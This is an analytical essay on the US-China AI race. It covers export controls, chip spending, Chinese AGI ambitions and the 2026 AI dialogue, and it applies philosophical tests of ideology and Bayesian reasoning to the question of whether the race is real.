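China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before October 2022. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and a second of 204 billion in 2019. A third, in May 2024, was worth 344 billion, or about $47 billion. The trade association SEMI publishes figures for what chipmakers in China spend on new equipment:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
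|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ($ billion) | 13.5 | 18.7 | 29.6 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 49.6 |

Spending more than doubled in the two years to 2021 and rose by 75 per cent in the two years after the controls, so the table shows no sudden break in 2022. But it can't show what China would have done if left alone, because the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2020. Some of the later spending was also stockpiling by companies that expected the controls to tighten.

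The political reaction is easier to see. On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its chip controls, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls such exchanges a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in more dangerous places, such as the Taiwan Strait. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo drafted a reform programme in 2024 partly to overcome "technological chokepoints".

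All this is good evidence that the controls provoked China, but weaker evidence that talk did. A government that can't buy the chips it wants will try to make them, whether or not anyone has used the word "race". Talk may still have mattered indirectly, since Biden's officials imposed the controls partly because they believed in a race to AGI.

One episode separates the effect of words from the effect of policy fairly well. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that China wasn't getting America's best chips, or even its third-best, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the chip. China moved towards self-reliance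 even though American policy had softened. But Chinese regulators also said they were worried about security flaws in the chip, and they had Chinese chipmakers to protect, so Lutnick's remarks may only have given them a good occasion to act.

Talk of a race to AGI has been slow to create one. Altman warned of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI in 2017. Eight years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major Chinese investment in one. They use this to argue that the American story is false, but it also counts against the view that the story is quickly becoming true.

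### What Chinese safety advocates say

The White House published the Action Plan three days before the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, who was there, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting brought up the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A Chinese official who dislikes a safety rule can now ask why China should slow down when the Americans have promised not to, and American opponents of regulation make the same argument about China.

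This is one anonymous remark, reported second-hand, and its speaker had a reason to want Americans to change their tone. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly complains under her own name that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Neither names a Chinese safety rule that failed because of that framing.

China's official message hardly changed. The columnist Thorbecke recounts that Trump declared America had started the AI race and was going to win it, and that days later Premier Li Qiang told the conference that AI must not become "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises". *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the conference, found Li's main points on safety and cooperation very similar to those he had made in 2024. But a change would probably be least visible in a speech to foreign guests.

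American policy has also created practical obstacles to cooperation. According to The Wire China, the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists hawkish attitudes in both countries among the difficulties facing the body China created as its counterpart to those institutes. Another difficulty it lists is that China's leaders care most about economic growth and might not do much about catastrophic risks even if Americans were friendlier.

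Chinese leaders were saying more about safety by July 2026, after another year of race talk. At that month's conference, Xi spoke publicly about losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese officials saw the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, being close to the front of the race made China's leaders more willing to discuss its dangers. She leaves open whether they will act on what they say.

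### Would China have raced anyway?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, attributes the technological competition to the two countries' different preferences for the world order. If so, changing the vocabulary would do little, because the disagreement would remain. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the anthology, agrees that competition over AI is inevitable, but thinks the arms race framing makes it worse by encouraging nationalism and leaving less room for collaboration.

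Americans weren't the first to talk this way, either. *AGI*, a set of slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), pairs Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world with a line about building "China's first-mover advantage". That line comes from China's 2017 plan, which set off much of the American alarm. American speeches weren't the plan's only cause. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the government's "Sputnik moment" came in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

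The order of events can help show whether talk creates the race or the pressure is structural. If talk creates it, Chinese spending should rise above its earlier trend after American announcements, Chinese officials should cite those announcements when they ask for money, and both should decline when Americans soften their tone. If the pressure is structural, Chinese plans should predate the American announcements, or follow new American chips and models regardless of what Washington says about them.

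The order of events doesn't always show who was reacting to whom, though. Li announced China's AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy, in March 2024, but the government published detailed guidelines for it in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan, which makes the initiative look like a reaction to the plan. Governments also act on what they expect. China may have started its chip fund in 2014 because it foresaw that the United States would one day cut off its supply, in which case the fund was partly a response even though it came first.

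On the whole, the order of events supports the structural reading of how China's efforts began and the security dilemma as the explanation for their growth since. There is less evidence that talk had much effect separately from the controls. The two are easiest to tell apart when words and policy move in opposite directions, as they may have in the autumn of 2026. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, and the United States tightened its controls again in November. If Chinese chip spending now jumps while the diplomats are talking, the controls will explain it better than the rhetoric.

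## What evidence could tell ideology from real pressure

China's chip spending may help separate the effects of talk from those of policy, but it can't settle whether the race is an ideology. Someone who calls it an ideology might mean that the idea of a race is false, that the idea keeps powerful companies powerful, or that people believe it for bad reasons. Each claim needs different evidence.

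### Three ways a belief can be ideological

The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished epistemic, functional and genetic charges of ideology in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which appears in Eagleton's anthology *Ideology* (1994).

The epistemic charge is that the evidence doesn't support the belief, or that believers mistake what kind of belief it is. Geuss lists four such mistakes, and people could make any of them about the AI race. They may present a value judgment as a fact, for example by saying America has to win as if this followed from data on chips. They may treat something people do as a force of nature, like the industry witnesses in Leach's study who said nobody could stop AI. They may take one group's interest for everyone's, for example by assuming that whatever helps OpenAI helps the United States. Or they may not notice that their belief is making itself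 true, which is what Arbel and Tokson suspect. Geuss sees nothing wrong with a self-fulfilling belief as long as people know it is one when they use it to justify what they do.

The functional charge is that the belief helps one group dominate another, either by supporting the group's power or by justifying it. If people think AI companies are too strong for any government to control, they may stop trying to control them, which supports the companies' power without making it seem right. The power also seems right if people think only these companies can protect democracy from China. Because some inequalities of power are legitimate, a critic has to show both that the companies benefit from the belief and that their power over others is illegitimate.

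The genetic charge concerns how people came to hold the belief. Geuss is most interested in motives that people couldn't admit to themselves without losing their reason to believe. For example, an executive might realise that he became convinced of the Chinese threat in the week a costly bill came before Congress. If he then finds no other grounds for his conviction, it was ideological in this sense, but he can keep it if he finds good evidence about China.

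Proving one charge doesn't prove the others. The American physicists who feared a German bomb in 1942 were wrong, but they were guessing from very little information and had no profits to protect. A true belief can also serve the powerful, as when arms manufacturers make money because an enemy really is arming. In *Explaining Ideology*, Bianchin tries to connect the three charges, partly through looping effects, in which a belief about people changes them until they fit it better. A government that believes in a race might hire people who think the same way and reward companies for speed, and the belief would then describe that government more accurately. Showing whether this has happened with AI would take separate evidence.

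The view that the AI race is an ideology is mainly a claim about where the idea of a race came from and what function it serves, so it could be correct even if China were racing as hard as it could.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by its origin. Companies that sell flood insurance have a motive to talk about floods, but that motive doesn't make a flood more or less likely. Likewise, knowing that an investment firm paid for a website about the Chinese threat doesn't help us work out how far behind China is.

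A suspicious origin is still a good reason to check a belief. Geuss accepts that we might examine such a belief more carefully than usual, and this matters most when we have to take someone's word for it. If a lobbyist reports that China is six months behind, her job is a reason to look for a second source, but not to conclude that China is two years behind. People can also make the opposite mistake of trusting a belief because its holders are sincere.

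The political theorist Jon Elster, in another essay in Eagleton's anthology, explains why bad motives are so hard to detect. He imagines a man who wants a promotion and believes he is about to get one. The man has excellent grounds for this belief, but he holds it because he wants it to be true. Nobody could discover this by comparing his belief with the evidence, because the two agree. Elster also quotes the historian Joseph Levenson on Chinese thinkers who defended their culture against Western claims to superiority. Levenson considered them apologists, but he wrote that "What is true is no less true because apologists insist on it".

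An AI executive might have good evidence that China is close behind and still believe it mainly because it gives him a strong argument against rules he dislikes. To find out why he believes it, we would have to see whether he changed his mind when the evidence changed.

### Why a useful belief needs a mechanism

The claim that the idea of a race persists because it serves AI companies is a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. Since effects come after causes, such an explanation has to show how the effects keep the thing in existence. Biologists can say that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, since natural selection favored animals with better hearts, which left more offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) says that anyone making such a claim about beliefs must identify a comparable process, deliberate or not, by which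 beliefs that serve the purpose spread while others die out. Elster had long insisted on this, seeing no general reason to think that a belief which serves an interest exists because of that interest.

*How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) gives the example of someone using a knife to tighten a loose screw, which isn't why people make knives. Similarly, much of the evidence about lobbying shows only that companies use the idea of a race to argue against rules. They may have picked up a belief that was already common for other reasons.

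Elster suggests that money could be a mechanism. Theories about society are hard to refute, so funders have some influence over which ones survive. Suppose ten analysts disagree about China, and technology companies fund only the three who are most alarmed. Five years later those three run large programmes and most of the others have left the field. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but the average expert is now more alarmed. If this has happened, analysts without industry money should be calmer on average, and funded analysts who become calmer should have trouble renewing their grants.

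A convenient mistake can also have an innocent cause. Elster borrows an example from the economist George Katona, in which a manufacturer says that a general tax increase will push up prices. The manufacturer is wrong about the economy, but in his own business a tax is one more cost to pass on, like a wage increase. The head of an AI company could make a similar mistake about countries. His customers might leave if he delayed a model by three months, so he assumes that a country that delays will lose just as quickly. The belief suits him, but he holds it because of what he sees at work.

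Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, offers a more modest kind of functional explanation. A thing's usefulness may explain why it survives when it is in trouble, even if it doesn't explain how it began or what ordinarily keeps it going. He imagines that people founded golf clubs simply because they enjoyed the game. When the fees go up, members think about leaving, but they stay when they notice how many business contacts they would lose.

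Belief in the AI race might have begun with real news from China but persist because companies promote it whenever it weakens. This explanation requires someone able and willing to promote it. Pettit sees a problem when the benefit is spread across a whole society, because no individual gains enough to act. But there are only a few large AI companies, and each has a lot at stake.

A real threat would also keep reviving the belief in a race, so critics who use Pettit's argument need to look at what happens just before each revival. A new Chinese model or chip factory would suggest that people are responding to evidence, while an advertising campaign with no new facts would suggest that someone needed the belief.

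### Evidence that fits every view

The most familiar facts about the AI race are that companies are in a hurry, that they cite China when they oppose regulation, and that they would profit from less of it. These facts can't help us choose between the three views of the race, because we would expect them under each one. If the race is an ideology, companies cite China because the argument works. If the pressure is real, a company afraid of losing will also tell legislators about it, and will also profit if they cut the rules. If talk created the race, companies now fear one another and China, and behave the same way.

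Rising investment is also hard to interpret. A company may build data centres to beat a rival, to satisfy investors who have heard that there is a race, or because it expects customers to pay for AI whether or not there is a race. Asking who benefits doesn't help much either, since the companies gain from lighter regulation whichever view is right.

Under Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs, how much a piece of evidence should count depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Suppose we want to know whether a company keeps talking about the race mainly because it feels real pressure or mainly because the talk helps it avoid regulation, and we start by thinking these equally likely. The probabilities in the table are made up for illustration.

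| What we observe (invented numbers) | Probability if the company feels pressure | Probability if the talk is only useful | Our confidence in pressure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lobbyist mentions China | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| It publicly gives up revenue to slow China down | 30% | 15% | 67% |
| It does the same in private | 30% | 5% | 86% |

The last figure is 30 / (30 + 5), or about 86 per cent, and the others are calculated the same way. The lobbyist's remark hardly changes the figure, because we would expect it in either case. A public sacrifice is stronger evidence, but the company might make one to please the government. A private sacrifice is much better evidence that the company means what it says, because it has less to gain from pretending in private.

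With these numbers, it would take about 33 independent mentions of China by lobbyists to cancel out one private sacrifice. Lobbyists often work from the same briefing papers, so their mentions may not be independent. A long collection of quotations can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

If we were sure that no company had made a private sacrifice, our confidence that the pressure is real should fall from 50 to 42 per cent. But companies don't usually announce what they do in private. If outsiders heard about only one such sacrifice in ten, finding none should lower our confidence only to about 49 per cent.

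A company that sincerely believed a myth would also make sacrifices for it. A private sacrifice is therefore good evidence against the cynical version of the ideology view, in which companies don't believe what they say. It is weak evidence against Snyder's blowback, in which people come to believe their own myths, and against the view that talk created the race. Testing those two views requires evidence about rivals and rules as well as about what the speakers believe.

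### Seven tests

Political scientists use process tracing to find out what caused a particular event by examining the steps that led to it. In its hoop tests, failing rules out an explanation, but passing doesn't confirm it. An explanation that passes a smoking-gun test gains strong support, though it could fail and still be true.

Andrew Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that such tests draw informally on Bayesian logic. The private sacrifice in the example is roughly a smoking gun. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, the name comes from finding a murder suspect with a gun that has just been fired. Few murderers are caught that way, so the lack of a smoking gun doesn't clear a suspect.

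The table lists seven questions and the answers we would expect under each view. Here, the ideology view means that speakers are mostly serving their own interests, whether or not they realise it.

| Question | If the race is an ideology | If the pressure is structural | If talk creates the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do policy demands change when the facts do? | No. The demand stays and the reasons change. | Yes. Demands ease when the lead grows or rivals face the same rule. | They change when people describe the rival differently, even if the lead stays the same. |
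| Do speakers bear costs? | Rarely. They cite the race for things that help them. | Yes, if the cost sets the rival back. | Yes, but only after the talk has convinced them. |
| Do private and public statements agree? | Often not. In private they worry more about profits or regulation. | Yes. They are just as worried in private. | Yes, but their private worries grow out of public claims. |
| Do governments act as their words imply? | Only where it suits influential interests. | Yes, even when it hurts their own companies. | Increasingly, as officials come to believe the talk. |
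| Does the rival behave as if racing? | Not necessarily. It may want something else. | Yes, and it would do so without hearing any speeches. | Yes, but mostly after the speeches. |
| Do actors slow down when rivals do not? | Yes, when it suits them, and they lose little. | Rarely, and those who do lose ground. | Yes, if they stop believing that the rival is racing. |
| Do standards fall where rules bind everyone? | They may, since companies wanted lower standards anyway. | No, as long as the rules cover every important rival. | No, unless people think that a rival is cheating. |

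The answer may differ between companies and governments. American developers could be under real pressure from one another while the race with China is mostly an ideology, or the other way round. A race can also be both an ideology and a real competitive pressure.

Policy demands can reveal what a speaker wants. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal by different means, as a sign that behaviour is directed at a goal. Suppose a company opposes a testing rule on the grounds that America's lead is too small to risk. When the lead doubles, the company says the rule would endanger a healthy lead. When China then adopts the same rule, the company says America should compete by being freer. The company seems to be using the race as a means to avoid the rule. It may still be right about the rule, which could be badly designed whatever China does.

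Harm to a speaker's own interests is good evidence of sincerity only if the speaker foresaw and accepted it. Elster argues that beliefs which grow out of an interest often fail to serve it. For example, a man who expects a promotion may become so overconfident that he doesn't get it. Similarly, the chip controls that hurt Nvidia don't prove that the industry's talk of a race was sincere, because companies may have promoted the idea for their own benefit without foreseeing the controls.

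Private statements are more informative when they contradict public ones than when they match them. If executives dismissed the Chinese threat in an internal message while their lobbyists were warning Congress about it, that would be very strong evidence for the cynical version of the ideology view. Matching statements wouldn't rule out ideology, because the executives could have talked themselves into a convenient belief.

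A government's actions can contradict its words for innocent reasons. Officials may disagree with one another, or a president may trade away one measure to get another. What a government does repeatedly is therefore better evidence, especially when acting on its words would cost powerful companies money.

If China is putting little money or computing power into AGI, the claim that it is racing to build AGI is hard to defend. Heavy investment would be consistent with the claim but would not prove it. Even if China is investing little, realists could still say that the United States has to hurry because China might start racing later. But they would then be describing a race against a possible rival, and would need to say how quickly China could catch up.

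A slowdown counts as evidence only if the company or country could have kept going. A developer that delays a model because it doesn't work, or because chips arrived late, hasn't chosen caution over speed. If a developer does choose caution, then loses customers and drops the new precautions within months, the pressure was real. If it loses almost nothing, the pressure was weaker than people thought, at least for a company in its position.

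The last question in the table is especially useful for lawmakers because they can create the conditions for testing it. Suppose developers say they would spend longer on safety testing if their rivals weren't rushing. A rule that requires the same tests of every model sold in the country, including foreign ones, would remove that reason for testing less. Developers who meant it should support the rule, or at least follow it without looking for loopholes. If they fight it as hard as they would fight a rule that applied only to them, competition was probably not their main objection. They could reply that foreign developers might skip the tests and sell elsewhere, but the strength of that reply would depend on the size of those other markets, which we can measure.

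## Whether the United States and China are racing for the same thing

Claim 2 in the case for deregulation is that the competitors want the same thing, and Americans who warn about China often have AGI in mind. Several Chinese companies say they want AGI too, but China's government talks mostly about spreading AI through the economy. Since 2025, the American government has increasingly talked about spreading AI through the economy as well.

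### What China's leaders mean by general AI

In a 2017 plan, China's government aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who argued that China was racing to AGI and a Skeptic who disagreed. The Believer counted the plan as early evidence. The Skeptic replied that officials in 2017 cared about facial recognition, driverless cars and factory automation, and that their AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, on dozens of small research projects.

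The two disagreed most about how to translate one phrase. In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo (the Communist Party's two dozen or so top leaders) stressed the development of 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two can mean "general", which makes the whole phrase the Chinese term for AGI, or "general-purpose", which describes any chatbot that can both translate a letter and write computer code. China's leaders seem to have joined the race if they meant AGI, but they may only have been responding to ChatGPT if they meant general-purpose AI.

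A couple of months later, an article in the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, referred to the meeting and contrasted this kind of AI with specialised AI. The writer meant systems that can do many different tasks, and thought they were still at an early stage. The industry ministry then offered funding for the field, as well as for the metaverse and humanoid robots. It described projects with data centres of 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

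The Believer doubted that the Politburo had discussed the subject in 2023 without thinking of human-level AI, since everyone else was talking about it. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". He called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers.

The earlier article is the better guide to what the Politburo meant, because the party uses its newspaper to explain its decisions to officials. But Gao's article shows that two years later the more ambitious view had become respectable enough to print in that newspaper.

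Most official policy still concerns applications. ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked that the AI+ Initiative amounts to AI plus "literally anything but AGI". The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as the plan before it, according to OBOZ.UA's *Ставка не на первенство*, a Russian-language summary of an Axios article. The government wants AI in 90 per cent of the economy's sectors by 2030. It has good domestic reasons for this, since China's population has shrunk for four years in a row and factories will need robots to replace retiring workers. (Youth unemployment of about 19 per cent is a less obvious reason to automate.)

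*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as "obsessed with state control and adoption". Brookings researcher Kyle Chan reached a similar conclusion about adoption, telling a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that China's policymakers are not aiming for AGI and see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries.

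### What Chinese developers want

The people who run China's AI companies often sound like their American counterparts. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI as calling AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wanted his company to lead the world. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made a commercial case for AGI, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so a company whose AI could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world. In September 2025 Wu went further and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

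Other Chinese companies were less interested in AGI. Robin Li of Baidu said nobody yet knew how to reach it, and the start-up 01.AI had backed away from building its own large models.

Executives may talk about AGI to attract staff and investors, but in China such talk did not easily raise money. Liang complained that investors wanted quick profits. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI delusional, and softened his view only after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, when he said the company was "almost making me believe in AGI".

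In July 2026 Tang told employees that Zhipu, now called Z.AI, would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports. That September the company was raising $5 billion for more computing power and its next model, a system that learns without human help, according to OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026). Tang also promised billions of dollars for safety research, although he thinks discussions of safety remain superficial until someone has built AGI.

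At least some Chinese companies are in the same race as OpenAI and Anthropic, but they aren't working together as a national team. Asia Society describes Chinese developers as fighting one another for survival, and Z.AI earns over 60 per cent of its revenue by installing AI on customers' own computers.

### How much each country spends

If China were making an all-out attempt to reach AGI, it would need enormous data centres. Most of the figures in the table come from ChinaTalk and Chan, and the comparison of total spending comes from Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

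| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| One large company | Alibaba: about $18 billion a year for three years from 2025 | Microsoft: about $80 billion in 2025 |
| One large programme | Bank of China: $28 billion a year for five years | Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project: $100 billion a year intended |
| Expected AI spending in 2025 | $98 billion in the whole country | $320 billion by four companies |

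The gap in company spending has since grown. In April 2026 Chan put the four American companies' planned spending for the year at $650 billion, and after their first-quarter results Tom's Hardware put it at $725 billion. Alibaba's yearly figure is less than 3 per cent of either total. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026, but including that narrows the gap only slightly.

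The Chinese state makes up some of the difference. enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of a New York Times article, cites an estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, compared with the $285 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025. The government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025, but only part of this will pay for large models. The Bank of China's programme, for example, also covers robots, drones and new materials.

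Comparisons in dollars make China look somewhat weaker than it is. Qian reports that Chinese labs pay researchers roughly an eighth of what American labs pay, so they can hire more people with the same budget. But they can't buy more chips with it, and chips are the larger problem.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the clusters the researchers could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a count of data centres in China would miss. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI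 chips*.

### What low spending can and cannot show

Low Chinese spending on AGI could mean either that the government doesn't believe in it or that it does but can't get the chips. ChinaTalk's Believer said China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls allowed it. The Skeptic answered that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small data centres, many of which were underused. On this view, nobody believed in AGI strongly enough to bring the chips together.

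One weakness in the Skeptic's answer is that chips of different makes and owners are hard to combine, so a million of them aren't the same as ten clusters of 100,000. But the idle data centres do suggest that a shortage of chips wasn't the only problem.

A better test is what China does when it can get more chips. The United States now lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than any it had allowed since tightening its controls in 2023. Beijing made companies ask for permission to buy it, and in the spring of 2026 Asia Society reported that Nvidia had apparently sold none. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build up its own chip industry instead.

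China has turned down Nvidia chips to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought it would decide the balance of power, would be unlikely to do that. China's leaders seem to be planning for a longer contest in which dependence on Nvidia is the greater danger. The refusal is stronger evidence of their intentions than the spending totals, because they had a choice about whether to take the chips.

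Chinese developers have meanwhile been looking for chips wherever they can find them. Singh reports an unconfirmed claim, made in a social media post by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips are better than the H200, and Nvidia is not allowed to sell them to China. If DePue is right, Chinese companies may have had little need for the H200 because they already had access to better chips.

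The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad will make it easier to judge whether Beijing puts self-sufficiency ahead of AGI. If Chinese companies lose access to those chips and Beijing then lets them order large numbers of H200s, it probably held back earlier because they could rent abroad. If it still refuses, the case that it puts self-sufficiency first becomes much stronger.

Even a perfect record of past spending couldn't show what China will do next, because an American breakthrough might set off the crash programme that Gwern expects.

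### Whether China has moved towards AGI since 2025

ChinaTalk thought the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, but added that the evidence could change. For that to happen, the government or major investors would have to concentrate resources rapidly, and the tone of public statements would have to change.

Chinese officials' tone has changed somewhat. On a visit to a technology park in February 2026, Xi told entrepreneurs and researchers to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major projects. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

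The best evidence of a change in policy concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software. Mint reports that the model's release alarmed the Chinese government, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.AI said it had done so. This is a clear case of the government wanting a particular frontier capability, which doesn't fit the idea that China is content to apply whatever models it has.

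China could try to match Mythos without pursuing AGI. A model that can break into computer networks threatens China whether or not its leaders expect AGI, and a security dilemma would produce the same reaction. If China's government kept responding this way, it could reach AGI soon after the Americans without ever having made it a goal. But it would be following them, so it would have less to react to if they slowed down.

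China's use of resources has changed less than its tone. Chan thinks the country has a programme like the Manhattan Project, but one meant to make it largely self-sufficient in chips. The Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls, above all on semiconductors. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. Chinese chips had about 41 per cent of the home market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent before 2023. Robots are another priority and a main target of a new $138 billion state investment fund.

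The chip programme would help China build AGI if it later decided to. It would also help with phones, cars and missiles, and it began long before anyone in the Politburo spoke of general AI. The Skeptic is therefore still right about the government's main aim, though the case for this view is weaker than it was in 2025.

### What the United States says and does

Biden's officials believed in a race to AGI, and their policy suited it. The government restricted exports of the best chips in 2022, tightened the rules in 2023 and, in January 2025, published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import.

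Trump never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In 2025 his government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's controls, then allowed the sales three months later. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, which has six to seven times the H20's processing power by the measure in the export rules. Throughout this period he kept talking about winning the AI race.

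Critics found this inconsistent. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the H20 decision "a strategic misstep" that put America's economic and military edge at risk. They had a point if the race is for the most capable AI, because China's main weakness in that race is a shortage of computing power.

Defenders of chip sales to China, such as David Sacks and Howard Lutnick, define winning differently: they want the world's developers to depend on American technology. They argue that a Chinese programmer who writes software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch to Huawei's, and that each sale gives Nvidia money for research and takes a customer from Huawei. If winning means creating that dependence, export controls hurt the United States' position by forcing China to create a competitor.

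Lutnick hoped that selling chips to China would make it dependent on American technology. The theory is coherent, and it also suits Nvidia, but it depends on China buying the chips, and China has bought few. Its government has seen that dependence as a reason to refuse. Selling American technology may still work as a strategy in other countries.

In November 2026 the administration moved back towards Biden's approach. Its new rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, less than 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster. The government exempted systems that recommend products and posts to users. It seems most concerned about large models, which would make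 sense in a race to build the most advanced ones.

The rule also makes it harder to spread American technology to the kind of countries that America wants to win over from China. Most buyers of advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, although companies based in the United States can avoid this by reporting their activities.

A scandal probably affected the timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over his relationship with a Chinese executive whose former company the government suspects of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department normally writes its own rules, but it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written this one. Bessent had earlier voiced disagreements with Lutnick about chip restrictions, though he played them down after the rule appeared.

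The H20 and H200 sales fit a race for diffusion, but the administration hasn't followed that theory consistently either. Its members call both contests a "race" and can justify selling a chip or banning it without saying which contest they want to win.

### The prize both governments want

If winning means getting the world to use your technology, claim 2 is largely true. The Trump administration promotes American technology abroad. Meanwhile, Chinese companies offer models that anyone can download and adapt, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are selling more cloud computing in emerging markets. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

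Xi has been promoting this abroad. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he offered to help developing countries with AI and said the technology's development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

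Customers can use technology from both countries, however. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service because they are fast and cheap. A country can likewise run Chinese models on American chips. The United States and China can't both have 80 per cent of the market, but both can sell a great deal, and a lost customer may come back. The loser would be poorer and less influential, but wouldn't face the lasting domination feared in a race to AGI.

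### The US–China dialogue on AI

The two governments have also started to look for shared interests. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin talks on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Bessent as saying he wanted above all to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

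On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the first US-China talks on AI had taken place during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was visiting Washington that week, and the two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China called the meeting planned for November the next round, while the American government treated it as the first.

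The two governments also used different terms. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The announcement from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), mentions only artificial intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is no better evidence that Washington expects superintelligence than the Politburo's phrase is that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

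Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, he added the sharing of methods for testing advanced models to the possible topics, according to Mint. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but he also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

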